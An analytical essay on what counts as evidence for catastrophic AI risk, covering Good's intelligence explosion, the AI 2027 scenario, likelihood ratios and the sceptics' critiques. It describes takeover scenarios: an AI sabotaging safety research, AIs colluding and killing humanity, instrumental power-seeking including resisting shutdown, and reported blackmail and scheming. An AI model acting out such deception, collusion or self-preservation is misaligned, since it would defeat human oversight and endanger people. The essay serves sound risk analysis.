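# Scenario-based argument and the standard of evidence for catastrophic AI risk

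## What is claimed, and what it means for something to be evidence

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Estimates of that chance vary widely. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the main arguments, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini report that a few theorists expect extinction by default once AI is advanced enough, that Joe Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 above 10%, and that others doubt the risk is that high. The three philosophers advise readers to take the arguments as aiming at plausibility "rather than very high probability or proof".

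No AI system has yet caused such a catastrophe, so nobody can count past cases the way an insurer counts house fires. Much of the argument for the risk therefore rests on scenarios, which are descriptions of a sequence of future events, with or without a probability attached. Someone makes a scenario-based argument when they offer a coherent path to disaster as a reason to believe in the danger. People disagree about whether such a path gives any reason for belief and, if it does, how much.

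### Good's argument

Most later versions of the argument build on the one the statistician I. J. Good gave in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, opened his own long treatment of the subject by quoting Good's paragraph.

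Good began the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also guessed that AI would run on vast artificial neural circuitry, which was correct for the systems that came later. In a 1959 report, he had allowed for either utopia or the extermination of the human race.

Good's argument rests largely on its definition. If machine design is among the things at which the machine excels, it can design better machines, but the definition does not establish how much better they would be or how quickly they would arrive. Suppose the first round of redesign adds ten points on some scale of ability, the next adds five, the next two and a half, and so on. The rounds can go on forever and the total gain will never exceed twenty points. Good's reasoning supports repeated improvement, but an explosion also requires that the gains not diminish in this way, and a catastrophe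 would require considerably more than an explosion.

### Five steps to a catastrophe

The modern claim has five steps.

1. AI automates AI research. Systems take over the coding, then the running of experiments, and eventually the choice of what to study.
2. The feedback outruns diminishing returns. AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn (recursive self-improvement), and each round comes fast enough for progress to keep accelerating even as the easy discoveries run out.
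3. The resulting systems could overpower human institutions. Bales and colleagues describe three ways this could come about: abilities far beyond any person's, sheer numbers (software is cheap to copy), and voluntary handover, as when an army gives AI control of its drones.
4. The systems, or people using them, act harmfully. The usual reason for expecting this of the systems themselves is "instrumental convergence". Money, influence and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to seek them. People could also point an obedient system at harmful ends.
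5. Safeguards fail. Competing companies deploy too early, officials dismiss the warnings, or a system behaves well in testing and badly afterwards.

A very large population of AI systems no cleverer than people might also overpower human institutions, so someone who rejects the intelligence explosion has reason to lower their estimate of the risk, but not to zero. Breaking the argument into steps is useful because different findings bear on different steps. For example, a test of coding ability is relevant to whether AI can automate research, but has almost no bearing on what goals the resulting systems would have.

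Knowing how today's systems work may settle less about the early steps than one would hope. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mostly about how technology changes over long periods. Their example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who accepts that any single technology improves quickly and then levels off, but holds that each is followed by one that improves faster, so overall progress continues. An engineer who understands every detail of a current model has no special authority on how technology changes over the long run.

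### AI 2027

The running example of a scenario that covers all five steps is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project put online in April 2025. Four people wrote it: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, a forecaster who ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, who had done AI safety research; and Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it more engaging. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and did it again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

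Lifland explained the purpose in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. He said that plenty of people thought some kind of AI takeover could happen, but few had worked through what it would look like. A concrete story gives critics something definite to reject. He also said that a story feels "more pressing or real" to a wide audience than an abstract argument does, though this effect on readers is no reason to think the story is true.

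The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains AI mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026, its algorithmic progress is 50% faster with AI than it would be with people alone. In February 2027, Chinese agents steal the company's best model, narrowing its lead. In March, OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", which does the work of the best human programmer faster and more cheaply, and algorithmic progress reaches four times the human pace. By September, with a system called Agent-4, it reaches fifty times that pace.

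Training rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks but could check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases. Its resulting goals are to continue its research and gain influence, regardless of what people want. Researchers notice that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some safety work, as if it had been sabotaging that work. Someone leaks the researchers' memo in October. A committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to slow down, with the Chinese project two months behind.

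The AI Futures Project gives the story two endings from this point. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself. The successor becomes a trusted adviser to most of the American government, and in 2029 it agrees to a sham peace with its equally disloyal Chinese counterpart. In mid-2030 the AI that now runs both economies kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers cut the link between copies of Agent-4, question the copies separately and catch them in contradictory lies. They then build more transparent systems, and people remain in control.

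The team called the scenario their best guess and also one of many possible futures. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for human-level general AI, and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland told AXRP that they tried to choose the most likely outcome at the important junctures, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that AI with the wrong goals would kill every human.

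Five supporting forecasts accompany the story, and the AI Futures Project explains the purpose of each on its *Research* page. One covers computing power, including AIs trained with 1,000 times the computation of GPT-4. The others cover when a superhuman coder would arrive, the roughly one year from then to superintelligence, the goals the AIs would acquire, and the theft of models and research secrets. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that these supplements turn a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution to the debate.

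By Lifland's account, the story drew on only some of the forecasts. The computing figures and the hypotheses about AI goals went from the forecasts into the story, but the forecasts of dates and speed came later, when moving events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. These later forecasts influenced the spacing of some milestones, but they mostly explain the team's reasoning and were not the source of the story's dates.

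### Kinds of support

A scenario shows how events could fit together. A coherent scenario answers the objection that nobody can describe how an AI catastrophe would happen, but it does not show how many other sequences of events are equally coherent.

A deductive argument is stricter, because anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. The philosopher David Chalmers put Good's reasoning into this form in 2010. His first premise is that there will be human-level AI before long. The second is that if there is, AI that surpasses most people will follow soon after, and the third is that if that happens, AI far above human level will follow soon after. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, shortages and decisions to stop. The argument is valid, so any doubt must be about the premises. The third rests on a "proportionality thesis", which says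 that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Bales and colleagues point out that "proportionate" is meaningful only if intelligence can be measured in amounts. If we can only rank systems from less to more intelligent, we cannot say that one is 10% more intelligent than another. They also ask why anyone should prefer the thesis to the rival idea of diminishing returns, and they conclude that neither side has made a fully convincing case.

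A quantitative model turns assumptions into numbers by a stated rule. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses one to forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive. Its simpler method starts from data on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The data come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In early 2025 the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks, and Lifland and Jurkovic assumed this length would double every four and a half months. Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder would need to handle ten-year tasks on an extended version of METR's tests.

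Going from 15-minute tasks to ten-year tasks takes a little over 16 doublings, counting 2,000 working hours per year. That would take about six years at a steady pace, or about three if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave this acceleration a 45% chance, based on a few data points and an argument about how skill at long tasks might generalise. This assumption alone halves the time, before any allowance for AI speeding up its own development.

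The spread of results reflects this. Lifland's version of the simpler model had a median of 2027, his overall judgement was 2030, and three professional forecasters the team consulted arrived at 2033. Corrections in May 2025 moved the model's median to 2029. That December, the AI Futures Project replaced it with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding some three to five years later than the earlier model had. That month the team also added a disclaimer that the original forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because "there simply isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively". Readers can inspect the arithmetic, which is an advantage over a story, but the arithmetic does not make the inputs more reliable.

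Observations and experiments differ from all of these because their results can contradict a claim. An observation records what happened. Developers who wanted a system to win a boat-racing game rewarded it for points, and found that it steered in circles to collect points endlessly. In an experiment, researchers change a condition on purpose to see what follows. Bales and colleagues describe one in which Shah and colleagues trained a system to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters, and it learned to pick up shields. When they moved it to a setting without monsters, it kept collecting shields even though they no longer had a use. Both cases support one part of the claim about harmful action, that a trained system can come to pursue something its designers never intended. But neither system had any power to do harm, and these cases are not evidence about whether later systems will.

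### Two senses of "evidence"

Two people can disagree about whether a scenario is evidence and both be using the word correctly.

In the broad sense, evidence is anything that should shift a probability. Bayesians use the word this way, starting with a degree of belief and revising it as information comes in. Good was a Bayesian who, according to Gizmodo, did not believe in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability, because no data could have changed his mind if he had started from zero. Likewise, no data could change the mind of someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at exactly zero. In this sense, a rumour, a hunch or a well-built story can be evidence, though perhaps very weak evidence.

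The narrow sense of evidence comes from evidence-based policy, the practice of choosing public measures by their tested results. In this sense, a finding counts as evidence only if other people have examined the methods, repeated the work and got much the same answer. Opinion, intuition and anecdote do not count, however well informed the person who offers them.

A future catastrophe cannot, as a whole, meet the narrow standard. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that such futures can be neither proven nor disproven, only judged for plausibility. That seems right about the final catastrophe but too strong about the earlier steps that lead to it. Researchers can, for example, measure how much AI speeds up AI research, and repeat the measurement. The AI Futures Project also made its predictions concrete partly so that people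 could check years later who had been right.

### How far a piece of evidence should move an estimate

The broad sense of evidence is of little use unless we can tell strong evidence from weak. The likelihood ratio measures that strength. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. We update the odds on the claim by multiplying them by this ratio.

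A claim with a 5% probability has odds of 1 to 19. If someone could write a persuasive scenario in 90% of the worlds where the claim is true and in 60% of those where it is false, the ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 1.5 to 19, which raises the estimate to about 7%. If a measurement would give a particular result in 60% of the worlds where the claim is true and in 6% of those where it is false, the ratio is 10, and seeing that result raises the odds to 10 to 19, or about 34%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them for AI. Counting through 1,000 imaginary worlds, in 50 of which the claim is true, gives the same answers and also shows the cases where the evidence does not appear.

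| What one learns | True worlds that fit (of 50) | False worlds that fit (of 950) | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can write a persuasive scenario | 45 | 570 | 7% |
| Nobody can | 5 | 380 | 1% |
| The measurement gives the result | 30 | 57 | 34% |
| It does not | 20 | 893 | 2% |

The scenario changes the estimate so little because good writers can tell coherent stories about things that will never happen. Its value as evidence depends on the gap between the two percentages, and a story may convince everybody because it is told well. Failure to write a coherent scenario would have been more informative, since it would have cut the estimate to about a quarter of its starting value. Lifland described a small failure of this kind to AXRP: the AI Futures team tried for a while to write a good ending that would hold up even if solving the safety problem took longer than a few months,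 but could produce nothing that seemed realistic. That failure is some evidence, provided the team would probably have found such an ending if there were one.

Adding more scenarios does not help much either. Ten scenarios, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the estimate from 5% to about 75% if the ratios could simply be multiplied. But that is valid only if each new scenario would be a fresh surprise in a world where the claim is false, and scenarios that share premises would not be. Repeated measurements can also share faults. In addition, real measurements usually concern a single step of the argument. A result that is ten times more likely if AI can automate research is not ten times more likely if AI will cause a catastrophe, because it is not evidence for the other four steps.

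### Evidence, and enough evidence

By this arithmetic, the scenario is evidence in the broad sense, since its ratio differs from one. Whether it is enough evidence depends on the purpose. A standard of evidence is how well supported a claim must be before people accept it for a given use. An estimate of 7% could not support a statement that AI will cause a catastrophe, but it might well support paying for the measurement. Starting from 7% instead of 5%, the measurement would raise the estimate to about 44% or lower it to about 3%. Two ministries could accept the same 7% and reach opposite answers without misreading the evidence, if one were deciding whether AI companies must report dangerous test results and the other whether to ban further development.

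## The view that scenarios are not evidence

Some sceptics would object to the 7% before either ministry began to deliberate, because it came from updating on a story, and they think a story gives a government no evidence. They complain that the people raising the alarm have not supported it, but they do not claim to have shown that AI is safe. They also disagree with one another about what proper support would look like.

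### Three ways to convince a doubter

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) ask people who forecast extinction by AI how they got their numbers, as we would ask anyone who announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. They hold that a forecaster can persuade a doubter only by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or appeal to personal judgement, and that all three fail for AI extinction.

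Induction, the most familiar way to estimate a probability, uses past cases. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes how John Graunt, a London merchant, used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six, a calculation anyone could repeat. Insurers do much the same with drivers. Their estimates depend on the reference class (the set of past cases used to estimate how often something happens), but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice matters more in politics. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution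 and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these helps determine whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

Deduction needs a reliable theory. In one Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a man that night at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel inside one of six busts and assumes that everything else about his behaviour is predictable. Physics allows similar deductions about asteroid strikes. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments respond to it. Some forecasters estimate the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain's, and then assuming a figure for the brain's computing power. Even if both assumptions were right, we still would not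 know whether people could control such an AI.

That leaves judgement as the basis for estimates. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people selected for unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions) tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons the forecasters gave and found scenarios, so the percentages had no more support than the scenarios did. In one, an AI persuades the operators of critical systems to hand them over. In another, it cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipes us out. In a third, it looks for resources in space and leaves us alone.

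People who hold this view argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions does not make up for a lack of evidence. If someone who had predicted elections well said that aliens would land within a year, we would not start preparing. The usual scoring rules also barely penalise forecasters who exaggerate the probability of very rare events.

The argument does not apply equally to every step towards catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, and they approve of forecasting AI milestones, such as test results or economic effects, because those recur and forecasters can build a track record on them. Their view therefore allows justified forecasts of how soon AI will automate AI research. Their objection applies fully to the later steps, in which AI systems overpower human institutions and safeguards fail.

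### What a state owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting as an academic pursuit and don't mind companies planning around forecasts. They object when governments do so, because they hold that a liberal state may not restrict people based on a contested belief that those people could reasonably reject. Their example is a limit on "open" AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Such a limit would heavily burden some companies and developers. A minister would have to explain to them why a speculative risk justified that burden, and citing a forecaster's estimate of 10% would not be enough.

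Officials also disagree on what such numbers mean. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she estimated the chance of doom at 15% and presented that as optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about a thousand times smaller.

They look mainly for reasons why forecasters might set the risk too high. For example, people who already fear AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting it. They defend this one-sidedness in a footnote, arguing that people with high estimates carry the burden of proof because advocates use those estimates to justify restrictions. They conclude that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions would probably make an existential catastrophe more likely.

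A reader replied under the essay that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument. The reader asked how they know that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it, and whether a sound policy should also do some good if the risk turns out to be high. One can know whether a policy raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is. A driver can be sure that a seat belt helps without knowing how often people die in crashes. But crash records support that belief, whereas the claim that restricting AI would raise the risk would itself need support from induction, theory or judgement, and all three are as scarce for that claim as for the forecasts.

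Much of the case therefore rests on the premise about freedom, which belongs to political philosophy and does not depend on the evidence. Someone who fears a catastrophe could contest this premise by saying that they reasonably reject being exposed to one, and that a government that permits the exposure owes them an explanation too. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle protects people from restrictions but leaves open whether being put in danger by others counts as a restriction.

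### Probabilities for events that happen once

The most direct defence of the numbers came from Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), she argues that people who refuse to state a probability still make forecasts, but in vaguer language. To show how differently people read the same words, she cites an exercise in which 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to phrases about likelihood. The claim that restrictions would increase the risk is also a forecast, and she asks how large the increase would be.

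Numbers also show how beliefs are connected. In Hickman's example, one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The attack shocks the first person, who had given it a 1% chance and now raises their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second person had largely expected the attack, giving it an 80% chance, and raises their estimate only to 10.2%.

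Her figures contain an error. When an event that a person gave a 1% chance happens, their probability for any other claim can rise by a factor of at most 100, so the first person, who started from one in a million, could not coherently go above one in ten thousand. If anything, the error helps her case, because nobody could have caught it if she had written "very unlikely" and "still unlikely". But numbers can be consistent and still all be wrong, and we cannot use arithmetic to decide whether to start from one in a million or from 10%.

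Hickman cites forecasts about Ukraine as evidence that pooled judgement can be useful. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The pooled forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. Over the same weeks, *Foreign Policy* wrote that Russia probably would not invade, and Al Jazeera ran an article whose headline ruled it out. The forecasters did well, but this is one success, chosen after the outcome was known. The question also resolved within weeks and concerned a kind of event with many historical precedents.

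The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, which defends giving probabilities to events that do not repeat. Hickman thinks the exact spread of extinction estimates matters less to policymakers than identifying the warning signs that would come first. She shows that a probability for a unique event is meaningful and can help spot disagreements, but she does not offer a fourth way to justify such a probability to somebody who rejects it and will have to bear the burden of the policy.

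### A theory that could fail a test

Other sceptics want estimates to rest on a theory that observations could contradict. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for lacking one. The book claims that AI trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences very unlike ours and will kill everyone while pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the answer, since they founded the AI company Mechanize and report that their critics expect its work to destroy the world.

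One of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. The chapter on why AI would acquire alien preferences includes a dialogue of about 800 words between two creatures watching Earth from above, and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company and its AI, Mink. Barnett and colleagues found almost no experimental research in that chapter. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they ask that the theory also make predictions about earlier systems, so that people can check it in time. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee how easily developers could make language models behave well, and then declared that their theory had been compatible with this all along. An online appendix to the book lists misbehaviour by real systems, but the two sides dispute what those cases show.

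Yudkowsky and Soares discount good behaviour because developers train chatbots to seem friendly, so a chatbot would seem friendly whatever it was "really" after. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say this of anybody. A co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but we rightly ignore that possibility without specific evidence of a plot.

Yudkowsky had already answered this kind of argument with a different analogy in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024). A spokesman for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money, boasts that everyone who invested got back 144% after two years. He calls his forecast of further profits purely empirical and dismisses talk of fraud as theory. But an honest fund and a fraud would both have paid those early investors. To predict future payments from past ones, the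 spokesman needs a theory of what the fund manager is doing, just as his critics do.

In both the cookie and Ponzi scheme examples, the good behaviour is about equally likely whether or not the motive is honest, so its likelihood ratio is close to one and it should hardly change our beliefs about the motive. We trust the colleague and distrust the fund because of what we already know about colleagues and about funds that promise 20% a year. People disagree about that background knowledge for AI systems, so neither analogy settles whether a well-behaved chatbot is more like the colleague or the fund.

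Yudkowsky also denies that a theory is better for being easier to refute. Suppose one person thinks a coin is fair and another thinks it always lands heads. A single tail would refute the second theory and no sequence of flips would strictly refute the first, but nobody should assume that a coin found in the street always lands heads. He is right, but the example does not defend a theory that makes no predictions. Ten heads in a row are 1,024 times more probable if the coin always lands heads than if it is fair, so they would be strong evidence for the second theory over the first, even though they would not refute the first. A reasonable version of Barnett and colleagues' demand is that the alarming theory and its rivals should give different probabilities to something we can observe now.

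Some of the dispute could meet that demand. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and produced creatures that love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues say the comparison fails because natural selection acts only on genes, which don't record what an animal learns in its lifetime, while gradient descent, the standard way of training AI, adjusts every numerical setting in the network. They think a better comparison is a child brought up among people who all consider it immoral to lend money at interest. Such a child will very probably come to agree. One reader objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that gradient descent adjusts every setting only through a simple rule, which would itself fit easily into DNA, and that developers choose what to reward largely by intuition. Experiments can bear on this disagreement. The system that kept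 collecting shields after the monsters had gone was a small test of whether training produces the goal its designers wanted.

It is less clear how far such tests carry over to AI that could kill us. Yudkowsky and Soares believe there is a sharp line between AI too weak to do so and AI that could, and that a method must work the first time it is used on AI that has crossed that line. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle stretch. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through similar stages while developers find and fix faults. If they are right, we should be able to derive predictions about that stretch from the theory. If the line is sharp, we should expect less warning, but then the claim that it is sharp needs its own support.

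Another reader in the same discussion thought it silly to answer a logical argument by saying there is no empirical evidence. If present facts imply a future danger, the implication holds whether or not anyone has seen the danger. This is correct. In a valid argument, the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. Five premises that are each 95% probable therefore make the conclusion at least 75% probable, but if each is only 80% probable, the argument guarantees no minimum above zero. So observations that support the premises also support the conclusion, and it is unreasonable to demand direct observation of the conclusion. But this defense works only for arguments whose premises have support, and a parable about Mink does not provide that support.

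The falsifiability objection is also weaker against *AI 2027* than against the book, because the AI Futures Project gave dates and speeds that people can compare with events. But most of those predictions concern the automation of research, and the story's claims about what a very capable AI would want are much harder to check before such an AI exists.

### Stories, models and mismatched evidence

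In January 2026, *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extended the complaint to a whole style of argument. It uses "evidence" in the narrow sense. The author argues that a story persuades because each event seems to follow from the one before, and that this helps us only if real events follow one another in the same way. Somebody can always write a different ending. In one parable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a king threatens to execute alchemists who fail to turn lead into gold, and they try anyway. The post's author took the gold to mean godlike AI, which companies would go bankrupt trying to make, but Yudkowsky and Soares meant it to stand for making AI safe.

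The post's author is similarly suspicious of home-made forecasting models. When a Finnish city council considers a new railway, the author says, supporters produce an optimistic forecast and opponents a pessimistic one, each by adjusting how many drivers they assume will switch to the train. The AI Futures Project's first timelines model seems to have a similar weakness, since one largely intuitive assumption about acceleration could halve the estimated time to a superhuman coder. The railway example also suggests testing a model by letting an opponent choose the inputs and seeing which conclusions still hold.

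The author recommends that people without expertise trust only models that have academic consensus behind them, and says elsewhere that it is safest for them to stick to peer-reviewed papers. That advice would not have helped much on this subject. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and still found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". One paper stipulated that AI will develop motivations once it becomes aware of its own mortality. The author adds that the real test of a study is the criticism it receives after publication, which is a better standard that blog posts can also meet.

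The post's most useful criticism is that people offer evidence for one claim as if it were evidence for another. METR's tests mostly involve programming tasks whose answers a computer can check automatically, and the author denies that progress on them is any evidence of progress in other fields, or even in real programming work. That goes too far, because rapid progress in coding is somewhat more likely if AI is improving generally than if it is not. The criticism applies better when someone cites coding tests to show that AI will seek power.

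The author closes with the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. A claim with a prior probability of one in 10,000 needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 10,000 to become as likely as not, whereas a claim that starts at one in 20 needs a ratio of only 19. The maxim is sound, but we can apply it only once we know the claim's prior probability. The sceptics' arguments conflict on this point. Calling an AI catastrophe extraordinary means that such events very rarely happen, which is a judgement about a reference class. Anyone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view that no suitable reference class exists therefore loses the usual grounds for starting at either one in 10,000 or one in 20.

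One commenter objected that limited evidence is still evidence, and that keeping to the status quo is also a decision. The author answered that a creationist could say the same about the complexity of life, and that the money could go to causes with proven benefits instead of to AI. We can answer the creationist with likelihood ratios, since complex life supports a designer only so far as it is more likely with a designer than with evolution. We can therefore give weak evidence a small weight without treating every claim as supported. The point about money is harder to dismiss. The commenter replied that an investment sure to return 1–2% is not better than one that might return anything from 0 to 10% merely because we know more about it. That is true, although people who search many uncertain options for the best one tend to pick one they have overestimated.

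### Sixty years without an explosion

The sceptics discussed so far mostly object that the argument lacks support. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, goes further and treats the historical record as evidence against the danger. In the paper, dated 30 November 2025, he wrote that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness that a system develops by itself, or lethal misalignment that resists correction, all of which the argument requires. He wrote that experiments in self-improvement gave modest gains for a round or two and then levelled off, and that people had devised every major new design. Progress, he argued, followed smooth scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. He thought faults such as flattery and invented facts looked like ordinary statistical errors. He also wrote that rates of catastrophic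 failure were falling every year, but he cited no measurements.

Two of El Louadi's charts are weaker evidence than they appear. The first shows an "observed" line of steady progress with no sudden acceleration. He explains that he calculated the line by applying a scaling law to the growth in computing power, so it could not have shown a departure from that law even if one had occurred. The second shows annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit, regardless of how their abilities are changing.

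His record stops in November 2025, and his claim that nobody had observed strategic awareness was already disputed then. In their appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares had listed blackmail and scheming by the AI model Claude Opus 4, though Barnett and colleagues considered such behaviour rare and human-like.

El Louadi argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make us more sceptical that a catastrophe is near. But the absence of an explosion counts against a theory only to the extent that we would expect one by now if the theory were true. Good's explosion begins when machines can design better machines than people can, and for nearly all of those sixty years no machine came close. We would have seen no explosion whether Good was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. The experiments in which gains levelled off after a round or two are better evidence for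 El Louadi's view, because we would expect gains to fade if returns diminish. They are also the easiest part of his case to retest on systems that can do more of the research themselves.

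## The view that argument can be enough

People who defend the alarming view can concede most of the complaints about stories. They say that a scenario such as *AI 2027* illustrates the danger, while the support comes from an argument that doesn't depend on the story. That argument needs premises with support of their own, and its conclusion can't be so improbable at the outset that an argument of ordinary strength couldn't make it credible.

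### How improbable the claim is at the outset

Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), asked how good the case for powerful AI has to be before we take it seriously. He was then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which had produced most of the studies he relied on. By "transformative AI" he mainly meant systems that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress. He put the chance of such AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He also thought there was a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in human history.

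Karnofsky's first reaction to such claims was that they were too wild to believe. He suggests that this reaction usually rests on a simple reason to think a claim very improbable. For example, a start-up is very unlikely to be the next Google because a huge number of start-ups never come close. Karnofsky looked for similar reasons to doubt the claims about AI and found several.

The most demanding standard of evidence comes from counting centuries. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, and only one can be the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance for any given century falls below one in ten million. Karnofsky replies that a future that long would make us some of the earliest people ever to live, which makes it less surprising if our time matters unusually much. If there is a 10% chance that people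 will found a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has about a one-in-1,000 chance of being the decisive one. He admits that this is still about a hundred times too low for his purposes. He would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180 to raise the probability from one in 1,000 to 15%, or about 1.8 million to raise it from one in ten million.

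The burden looks much lighter if we count years of effort instead. Karnofsky cites a study of what someone would predict if they knew only how long people had been trying to build human-level AI, how much they had invested, and that they had not yet succeeded. The field dates from 1956, so the next few decades could contain a large share of all the effort ever made, and success in that time is more likely than it would be after thousands of years of failure. The study's best guesses were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. These figures depend heavily on how hard the task seemed at the start. Laplace's rule, a textbook formula for such problems, starts with even odds of success in the first year, and after 65 years of failure it would give about 54% by 2100.

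Economic history can support either side. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and transformative AI might mean growth of 100% a year. Karnofsky considers this gap a reasonable ground for doubt, especially about transformative AI arriving before 2036. He adds that growth accelerated over most of earlier history, and that one projection of the longer trend puts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The projection's author advised reading it loosely, because the model could not fully account for the industrial revolution.

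These starting points range from less than one in ten million to one in five. Karnofsky has shown that a sceptic cannot make the claim extraordinary just by picking the least favourable reference class, but by the same reasoning he cannot make it ordinary by picking the most favourable one. His more favourable figures also concern only whether transformative AI will arrive, so someone could accept them all and still think it very unlikely that such AI would turn on us.

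Other doubters would prefer to wait until a mature field of experts agrees. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky answers that no such field exists, because the question draws on AI, neuroscience, economics and history and belongs to none of them. His colleagues wrote technical reports partly to give critics specific claims to challenge, then commissioned outside reviews, and he thinks the case survived. The reviews give the case some support, though he allows that the people with the best rebuttals may have found the subject too silly to engage with. He also distrusts any habit of reasoning that would lead people living in the most important century to deny it. But avoiding that error does not make a habit of reasoning reliable, since a person who believed every such prediction would also avoid it, while raising many false alarms.

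### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident than Karnofsky. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains, they accept that nobody can easily foresee what AI will be able to do even a few years from now. But they argue it is easy to predict that, by default, whoever builds superhuman AI will lose control of it.

It can be reasonable to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A beginner playing chess against the world champion cannot predict the champion's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the champion, but the beginner can still predict who will win. On this view, the sham peace and the biological weapons in *AI 2027* are guesses at the moves, and showing that one is implausible does not change the likely result.

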